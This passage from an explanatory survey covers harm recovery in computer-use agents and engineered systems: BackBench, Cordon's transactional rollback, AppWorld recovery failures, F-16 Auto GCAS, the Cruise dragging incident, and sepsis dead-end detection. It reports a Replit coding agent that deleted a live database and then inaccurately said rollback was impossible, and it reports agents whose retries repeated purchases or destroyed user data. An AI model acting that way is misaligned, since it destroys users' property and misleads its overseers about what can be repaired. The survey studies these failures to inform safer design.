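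This explanation fits the paper's finding that the advantage over the unaided agent was clearest with the 15-step limit, where an agent that explores first and plans later runs out of steps. But a poor choice of plan also matters more under a tight limit, so the result fits the other explanation too. A second missing comparison, in which GPT-4.1 ranks plans by its own judgment without the eight attributes, would help to separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues mention this option but give no results for it. Comparing it with a random choice would show how much selecting a plan helps, and comparing it with the rubric would show how much it helps to tell the model what people want.

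The instructions to the raters also influenced the result. If two agents achieved the same outcome, raters had to choose the faster one. In one nearly identical pair of recoveries, both agents sent a message asking people to disregard an earlier one, and the participant chose the agent that finished after 13 seconds over the one that took 19. The rule is a reasonable way to settle ties, but it means that the video ratings cannot independently confirm the earlier finding that people value speed. Raters also had to ignore failed attempts, such as one to disable the network, although an owner watching an agent try this on a live machine might hold it against the agent.

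### Knowing that something is wrong

In BackBench, the agent starts with a description of what it has done wrong. An agent in ordinary use would instead have to rely on the harm classifier, which Li and colleagues assume is always right.

Existing classifiers are not very accurate. *OS-Harm*, a benchmark of 150 tasks that tests whether computer-use agents behave safely, includes an automated judge. The judge had an F1 score of 0.79 against human safety labels. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 when there are neither. If the two errors were equally common, the judge would miss about one in five unsafe runs, and about one in five of its alarms would be false. Harm should be rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark designed to provoke it, so a larger share of alarms would probably be false.

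A false alarm could cause harm. In the planning prompt, the model is told that it has done something "detrimental or dangerous" and asked for ways to reverse it. An agent that receives this prompt by mistake may revoke passwords or roll back files that were fine. Something is wrong in every BackBench task, so BackBench cannot show whether an agent would recognize a false alarm and change nothing.

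### Newer models left to themselves

Li and colleagues tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has since had several successors. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three open models return to an earlier state after a mistake.

The researchers began with tasks that an agent had completed, and kept only those in which replaying the same actions always succeeded. They returned the agent to a point partway through such a task, made it take some wrong actions and then gave it up to ten steps to get back. Because a changed settings file may leave no visible trace on the screen, they tested each recovery by replaying the rest of the original actions from the state the agent had reached. A recovery counted as successful only if the replay completed the task and the screen also matched.

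Agents that were not told to go back rarely did, and EvoCUA-32B, the strongest of the open models at ordinary tasks, succeeded less than 1% of the time. An explicit instruction and a picture of the target state raised success rates by about 18 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It was small for models with extra training on computer tasks, perhaps because that training used only examples that move forward.

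In BackBench, agents always receive an instruction to recover. This condition is more favourable than one without an alert, where an agent may carry on with its task from the harmful state.

Better recovery did not clearly lead to more completed tasks. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery step to full runs, the completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, both within the variation between runs. Two models that were weaker at recovery completed slightly fewer tasks. Some agents failed because they assumed they had returned to the right place. One tried to scroll through a list of fonts while a terminal window was covering the list.

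The mistakes in these tests are mostly small, such as text aligned the wrong way, and the goal is to restore an earlier state exactly. The spreadsheet leak can't be undone this way, because people may already have read the file.

### Holding actions back until they are safe to release

If agents can't reliably recover from harmful states on their own, the software around them can keep their changes reversible. Databases have long done this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or are all undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies this idea to an agent's whole task.

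In one example, an agent investigates a service outage. It reads log files that contain an API key (a password used by software), summarises them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the summary may expose the key to people who should not have it. Cordon handles the task in three phases.

1. *Prepare.* The agent works on a shadow copy of its files, so the real ones stay unchanged. The Slack message goes into an outbox and waits there. Cordon also records which results the agent derived from which, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the log with the key.
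2. *Validate.* Cordon examines the task as a whole and checks whether every change and message complies with the user's request, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. Because it follows the chain of derivation, it can flag the message even if the agent has reworded or encoded the secret.
3. *Commit or abort.* If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and sends the message. If not, it discards the shadow copy and the message.

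Aborting is a complete recovery because nobody outside has seen anything. Chen and colleagues report a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. In their test of 45 risky workflows, the unprotected agent carried out a forbidden effect every time. Adapted versions of existing defences caught 14 in time, and Cordon caught all 45. This is a strong result, but Cordon's developers selected the workflows and adapted the rival defences themselves. Even if the 45 were a random sample of such workflows, Cordon could still miss up to about 6% of them at the 95% confidence level.

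Cordon's protection ends when the task commits. Cordon would probably approve the malicious update and install it on the real machine, because every step looked safe. The later attack on other computers would then be outside the transaction. Holding actions in an outbox is also awkward when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, such as a flight confirmation number before it books the hotel.

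### Effects that no command can reverse

Restoring an agent's files does not undo effects outside the machine, such as an email the agent has already sent (*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, 2026). *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that reverting a local file does not retract a published release, and that cancelling an operation does not remove data someone has copied. It recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than by the command that performs it. After a spreadsheet is leaked in a message, for example, "message deleted" may be true while the leak continues.

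The usual alternative is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the earlier one. A refund compensates for a payment, and a correction partly compensates for a false message. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard arrangement, called a saga, in 1987. Each step of a long job has a compensating step, and if the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that use similar methods. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of everything the system has done.

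Compensation cannot offset every effect, and when several agents work at the same time, undoing one agent's changes may disturb another's. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back an agent's context, the text it works from, by deleting the latest part, but can reverse changes to the world only in some cases. If a system rolls back the context but not the world after an agent pays an invoice, the agent may pay it again because its context no longer records the payment.

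*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run and retain memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems from 2026 and concludes that, with each of them, someone still has to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

With better labels on tools, an agent would at least know whether and how it can undo an action. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets tools carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these hints do not specify which action reverses a tool's effect, who is authorized to take that action, what it costs or how long it remains possible. An agent with that information would know, for example, that it can restore a deleted file for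 only 30 days.

### Recoveries that cause new harm

Agents that write code often don't notice that they have something to repair. Suppose an agent writes one block of code that adds an item to a cart, saves an address and places an order. The code fails while placing the order, after the first two steps have taken effect. The agent sees an error message, rewrites the block and runs it again from the top, repeating the first two steps.

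In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often recovery goes wrong, using recordings of agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, payment, mail and other apps. The failures came from the agents' own code, whereas earlier tests had mostly injected faults. They sampled 200 failed blocks of code and replayed them to compare the databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. In 143 cases, they could confirm that part of the block had taken effect and could tell how the recovery turned out. In 30 of those, the recovery did something the task did not allow.

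Weighted to represent all the recorded failures, this comes to 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. In four, the agent destroyed something that belonged to the user, for example by emptying a cart that was full before the run began. In the other six, the agent made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The damage remained at the end in all 30 cases.

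Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and most of the models were old or small, so the rate may differ for current agents. Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that some of the wrong orders could have been ordinary mistakes unrelated to the failure. A comparison with blocks that ran without an error would have shown how many were.

The standard protection against repeated effects is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to each operation. If the same key arrives twice, the service returns the earlier result instead of running the operation again. In a trial with 17 of the failures and one small model, keys that the model chose made no detectable difference, because the model gave the repeated operation a new key. Keys derived from the request's content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But they would also have matched legitimate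 requests in 30 of the sampled cases, such as adding a product again after clearing the cart. No key can catch a wrong order that the agent places for the first time.

### Whether recovery weakens prevention

Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers may put less effort into preventing harm if they believe an agent can repair harm it has caused. They respond that recovery should be one of several safeguards, used alongside prevention and not as a substitute for it.

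They say how they want developers to use recovery but give no reason to expect developers to use it that way. None of these experiments measured whether people give an agent wider permissions, or check its work less often, once it has an undo function. This would be fairly easy to test by giving two groups the same agent and telling only one group about the undo function.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes that the harder an action's effects are to repair, the more evidence and independent review the action should need in advance. By the same rule, it would be reasonable to require less for an action that the agent can fully reverse. A developer who has tested the rollback of a shadow copy can let an agent edit files freely inside it. The danger is overestimating what an undo repairs, for instance by letting an agent post to any Slack channel because it can delete the message afterwards.

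## Records of systems and decisions in real use

Records of real use include failures that nobody thought to put into a simulator. They are weaker evidence of how often a recovery fails, because people have to notice and report each failure. They also rarely show what another policy would have done in the same situation. The fighter jets and the automated car described here ran on engineered controllers, not reinforcement learning agents, although the car used machine learning to predict where people would walk. Their designers still had to decide when a recovery should start, what losses were acceptable and how the system should act under uncertainty. The records show how some of those choices worked out.

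### A jet that pulls itself up

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for a US Air Force magazine, describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control of a student's F-16 on a training flight. The student had turned so hard that he lost consciousness, and his jet fell from more than three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, watching from his own cockpit, called on him to recover. Less than four seconds before the jet would have hit the ground, Auto GCAS rolled it upright, made it climb and levelled it off.

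The Air Force had tried warnings first. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) report in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that pilots flying working aircraft into the ground accounted for a quarter of the service's fighter losses over forty years. A warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot is about to pull up anyway. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) report in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots learned to ignore such warnings or switched them off. Warnings also can't help a pilot who is unconscious.

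Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if a recovery began now. The recovery is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The system uses a digital terrain map and the jet's position to compare this path with the ground ahead. It divides the map area in front of the jet into strips across the flight path and builds a terrain profile from the highest point in each. If the predicted path touches this profile, the flight controls carry out the recovery and then return control to the pilot.

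The system therefore checks whether the jet is about to leave the feasible set of one recovery policy, a fixed pull-up. A sharp turn might sometimes clear a hill that a pull-up would hit, but the system cannot choose it. However, engineers have only one manoeuvre to predict and test. Pilots also learn this manoeuvre in training, which helped test pilots to trust it, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

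### Why avoiding the crash comes last

The designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause an accident itself.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must not get in the way of the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the system follows the higher-priority one. Griffin and colleagues explain that it becomes inactive if trying to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

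The purpose of the system comes last mainly because pilots can turn it off. According to the FAA VAIL Project, pilots will switch off a system that constantly interferes, and it will then protect nobody. Suppose one version would prevent every ground collision if left on, but annoys half of the pilots into switching it off, while another acts later, prevents 90% of collisions and annoys no one. If the pilots who switch off the first version face the same risks as those who leave it on, it prevents only 50% of collisions.

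The first requirement is harder to interpret. Any manoeuvre close to the ground has some risk, so a rule against all risk of harm would stop the system from ever acting. In the 2009 NASA presentation *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog gives a more workable version, in which the system should act only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse. This version compares the manoeuvre with what would happen without it. Almost any manoeuvre is better than none when a jet is four seconds from the ground and its pilot is unconscious, but an unexpected 5 g pull-up could well be worse than doing nothing if the jet's navigation data may be wrong.

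"Reasonable certainty" also allows some doubt, unlike the strict priority studied by Shakerinava and colleagues, so an engineer applying the NASA version has to decide how much is acceptable.

### How pilots set the trigger

To find out when an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance, the developers asked pilots to fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped identify pull-ups started earlier or later than intended. Lyons and colleagues call the resulting margin the *nuisance budget*. It runs from the point at which pilots no longer consider a recovery a nuisance to the last point at which a full-performance recovery would just clear the ground.

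Earlier attempts had used height above the ground instead of time, but the height a fighter needs to recover depends on how fast it is descending. A jet descending at 150 metres per second loses 225 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres per second loses 30. A trigger set at 225 metres would constantly interrupt low flying, and one set at 30 metres would act too late in a dive.

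The pilots wanted recoveries to be aggressive as well as timely. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) express this as two conditions in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*. The jet's closest approach to the ground must equal a preset buffer, and until that moment at least one control command must be at its permitted limit. A gentle pull-up that starts early and clears the ground by a wide margin fails both conditions. Pilots may regard it as unnecessary, because they could have waited longer and pulled harder themselves.

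An engineer who had not consulted pilots might easily have chosen the opposite. A learned recovery policy with a penalty on acceleration, for example, would tend to start early and pull gently. It would look better on safety margin and comfort, but pilots would probably switch it off.

These preferences are better evidence than most of the survey answers about recovery plans, because the pilots expressed them by pulling up in a real aircraft. But they apply to people who fly close to the ground for a living, and the passengers of a light aircraft might prefer a much earlier and gentler recovery.

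Altunkaya and Özkol also show how the conditions can fit into the theory of control barrier functions. Their controller adjusts how fast the jet may approach the buffer according to its pitch, bank and speed, and a second set of barrier functions keeps the commands within the aircraft's limits. The controller avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives. The F-16's own system predicts a trajectory instead, which takes more computation.

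### Counting the aircraft saved

In development tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. The runs were staged, so this record does not establish a failure rate for real emergencies. In a random sample of emergencies, the same result would put the failure rate below about 0.2% at the 95% confidence level. Under Skoog's test plan, the first runs left at least four seconds in which a late recovery could still succeed, and no run left less than 1.5 seconds. The crew could also stop the sequence when they reached their comfort threshold. These limits were sensible protection for the test pilots, but they kept the tests from covering recoveries with the least time to spare.

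The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Counting each save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness, and even the instructor did not know at first whether the system had pulled the jet up or the student had woken in time. They worked it out later from a recording of the cockpit display. The case for a save is strong when the pilot was unconscious, but weaker when the pilot was awake and might have reacted half a second later.

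A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, the recoveries that nobody needed and the hours flown, so it cannot give a success rate. A fall in the accident rate is better evidence. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that the system significantly reduced such accidents in military fighters after manual warnings had failed to do so.

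The system might also change how pilots fly. The cockpit display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as the jet nears the point where the system takes over. The 15 test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed said the arrowheads helped them anticipate the system. But a pilot could also use them to judge how much closer to the ground the jet can fly. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always step in may fly more aggressively. Li and colleagues raised the same concern about developers and computer-use agents, but here it applies to the user. Interviews with test pilots cannot settle whether this happens, because the effect would show up in how ordinary pilots fly after several years with the system.

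### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

When an automated car cannot safely continue its trip, its standard recovery is to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that SAE J3016, an industry document that defines automated driving terms, uses the phrase for a stable, stopped condition that reduces crash risk. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible. A car stopped on someone's leg could arguably meet the definition, because the definition concerns the state of the car.

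On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was driving through San Francisco with nobody on board. In the next lane, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. The table follows Koopman's reconstruction, with speeds and distances converted to metric units.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
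| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds after | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds after | The car starts to pull over and drags her along |
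| 8.8 seconds after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The initial impact may have been avoidable, because braking as soon as she entered the lane would have stopped the car in time. But the second part of the accident matters more for recovery, because the car had already stopped and then caused further injury by moving again to reach a safer place.

Three errors led to that decision, according to an engineering analysis described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software misjudged where the woman was, where the car had hit her and where the car itself was, partly because the car's body hid her from its laser sensors at close range.

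If the collision had been the glancing side impact that the software inferred, with nobody in the way, pulling over would have been reasonable, because a car that leaves the traffic lane is less likely to be hit and stops blocking the road. But a person was underneath the car, so almost any movement was dangerous and the best action was to stay still. The analysis found no hardware or software fault, so the recovery policy apparently did what its designers intended.

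Koopman notes that the woman's lower legs and feet were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither identified nor tracked them. Her body held the car back, and the left front wheel began to spin. The software classified this as a problem with the car's movement and brought it to a gradual stop, without recognising that someone was trapped. Without this simple check for abnormal motion, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

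### What a short wait would have cost

The car paused for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that it should have waited for its remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact and saw on slightly delayed video that the woman had been thrown onto the bonnet, but by then the car was already pulling over. Even a ten-second wait might have given them time to intervene.

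A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, and that a minute's wait would reveal whether anyone is trapped. Waiting is then better whenever the chance that someone is under the car is above 1 in 10,000. When a car has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, the chance must be much higher. The argument holds even if the software can't work out where she was, as long as it can detect that her position is unknown.

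Koopman conjectures that harsh criticism of Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic may have influenced the choice to move at once. If so, complaints pushed Cruise's engineers towards moving quickly, whereas pilots' dislike of interruptions led the designers of Auto GCAS to delay its intervention as long as they safely could. Complaints are a poor guide to how to weigh a blocked street against a pedestrian trapped under a car, because blocked streets are common and visible while trapped pedestrians are rare.

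The NASA version of "do no harm" would have favoured staying put, since the car could not be reasonably certain that moving would not make things worse. But a car that stops on a railway crossing has to move even if its sensors are unreliable. The rule requires a designer to compare the dangers of moving and staying put in each situation, and a single standard manoeuvre doesn't allow for that.

A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Cruise first labelled the crash a minor collision and left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, an omission Cruise later acknowledged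 in a statement. Koopman argues that this failure to disclose did more than the crash to end the company's operations. Communication had no clear average weight when Li and colleagues' participants compared recovery plans, but they were imagining themselves as the harmed party, not as a regulator deciding whether the operator could continue.

The evidence comes largely from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the most favourable picture possible. Details that embarrass the company, such as the legs on camera, are therefore easier to believe than claims about what nobody could have foreseen. One crash also cannot show how often pulling over after a collision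 helps, because doing so may have been harmless in many earlier incidents that nobody had reason to reconstruct.

### Which patients were beyond help?

Doctors also make recovery decisions without seeing the whole state. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* uses hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition that can follow an infection. It looks for patients whom no treatment could have saved, and for treatments that made patients more likely to reach that point. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to decisions that doctors had already made, so no algorithm treated anyone.

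The records covered 19,611 patients in intensive care, of whom 1,881 died. Each record contained 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour periods. The researchers described treatment by the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each dose had five levels, which gave 25 possible treatments at every step.

One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state. A second, trained with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, estimated the lowest chance of death after each treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. A third, trained with a reward of 1 for leaving intensive care alive, estimated the greatest chance of recovery. The discount factor was 1, so exact values would be probabilities, with a minus sign for death.

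If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the two exact numbers add up to 1. The third network therefore provides no new information in theory, but it gives a check on the second when both are estimates. The paper also derives a rule for choosing treatments. If *Q* is the second network's value, which runs from −1 for certain death to 0 for no risk, then

chance of choosing a treatment ≤ 1 + Q

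If a patient would have at least an 80% chance of dying after a treatment, whatever doctors do later, that treatment should be chosen at most 20% of the time. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing the best treatment. This is useful because the records show only what doctors tried, and a hospital can't experiment on patients to fill the gaps.

The researchers trained the networks on most of the patients and tested them on 2,660 who survived and 282 who died. They raised a red flag when the estimated chance of death was above 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was below 75%.

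| Red flags among the test patients | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments flagged 24 hours before the end of the record | More than 12% | 0.6% |
| Patients already on a dead-end course up to 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Patients who stayed flagged for more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The flags clearly help predict who will die. But even a low rate of false alarms matters, because far more patients survived than died. If the percentages in the second row apply to the whole test group, they correspond to about 8 patients who died and 5 who lived. More than a third of the patients flagged as beyond help at that point would then have recovered.

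### Why the records cannot prove a dead end

Calling a patient's state a dead end means that no possible treatment could save them, but each patient received only one series of treatments. When a patient dies, the record doesn't show whether another series would have saved them. The networks estimate this by comparing patients who seem alike, so they depend on the 44 measurements capturing everything that matters. They also consider only fluids and vasopressors, and surgery or a different antibiotic might have saved a patient whom no dose of either could.

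Doctors also choose treatments based on how ill a patient looks. Doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply four to eight hours before the first flag. The treatments may have done harm, or doctors may have treated patients more aggressively because they noticed them getting worse. The researchers argue against a simple difference between the groups because 77 survivors and 74 patients who died had similar severity scores and network estimates before the flag. This makes the comparison fairer, but doctors could still have seen differences at the bedside that the database did not contain.

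The study's definition of death creates another problem. It used the last record of each patient who did not survive, even when staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked for treatment to stop. Suppose doctors believe a certain group of patients is beyond help and withdraw treatment from all of them. They all die, and a network trained on the records learns that their condition is always fatal. If hospitals then used the network's flags to decide when to withdraw treatment, later records would seem to confirm the prediction.

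The flags are looser than the formal definition of a dead end, which requires death to be certain. The researchers set the threshold at an estimated 25% chance of death because it best separated the patients who died from those who survived. They also used the median value across the 25 treatments instead of the highest, because the highest estimate could be an error. A state could therefore be flagged even though a few treatments still looked promising.

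*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* warns against treating a red flag as a certain dead end or using it to deny a patient care. The researchers had not yet tested the method on another hospital's records or asked clinicians to review its advice. Using a flag to prompt a doctor to look again is more defensible, because a mistaken flag would then take up a few minutes of the doctor's time, while a mistaken decision to stop treatment could lead to the patient's death.

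### A rollback that worked after all

A software agent can also wrongly report that a loss is permanent. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. By Lemkin's public account, the agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it restored the data.

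The agent had in effect reported a dead end when the chance of return was close to 1. The Cruise car's software made the opposite error by treating a dangerous recovery as safe. The agent's error could have been just as damaging if Lemkin had believed it, because he might have rebuilt the database from memory, or let the agent do so, while a complete copy still existed. Under Li and colleagues' standard of mitigation "to the extent possible", an agent that makes this mistake could also declare the recovery finished.

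When an agent says that nothing more can be done, its statement needs a check that does not rely on the agent. Software could list the available backups and restore one into a separate copy, so that a failed attempt would leave a damaged database untouched. Accurate tool labels, like those *Can You Undo It?* proposes, would also help.

Lemkin's experience is one user's account of one incident, and people have more reason to publicise a deleted database than an uneventful rollback. The incident shows that an agent can make this mistake, but not how often agents do, or whether another agent would have found the rollback. Researchers could find out by giving several agents the same deleted database and a working backup, and counting how many restore it before telling the user that the data are gone.
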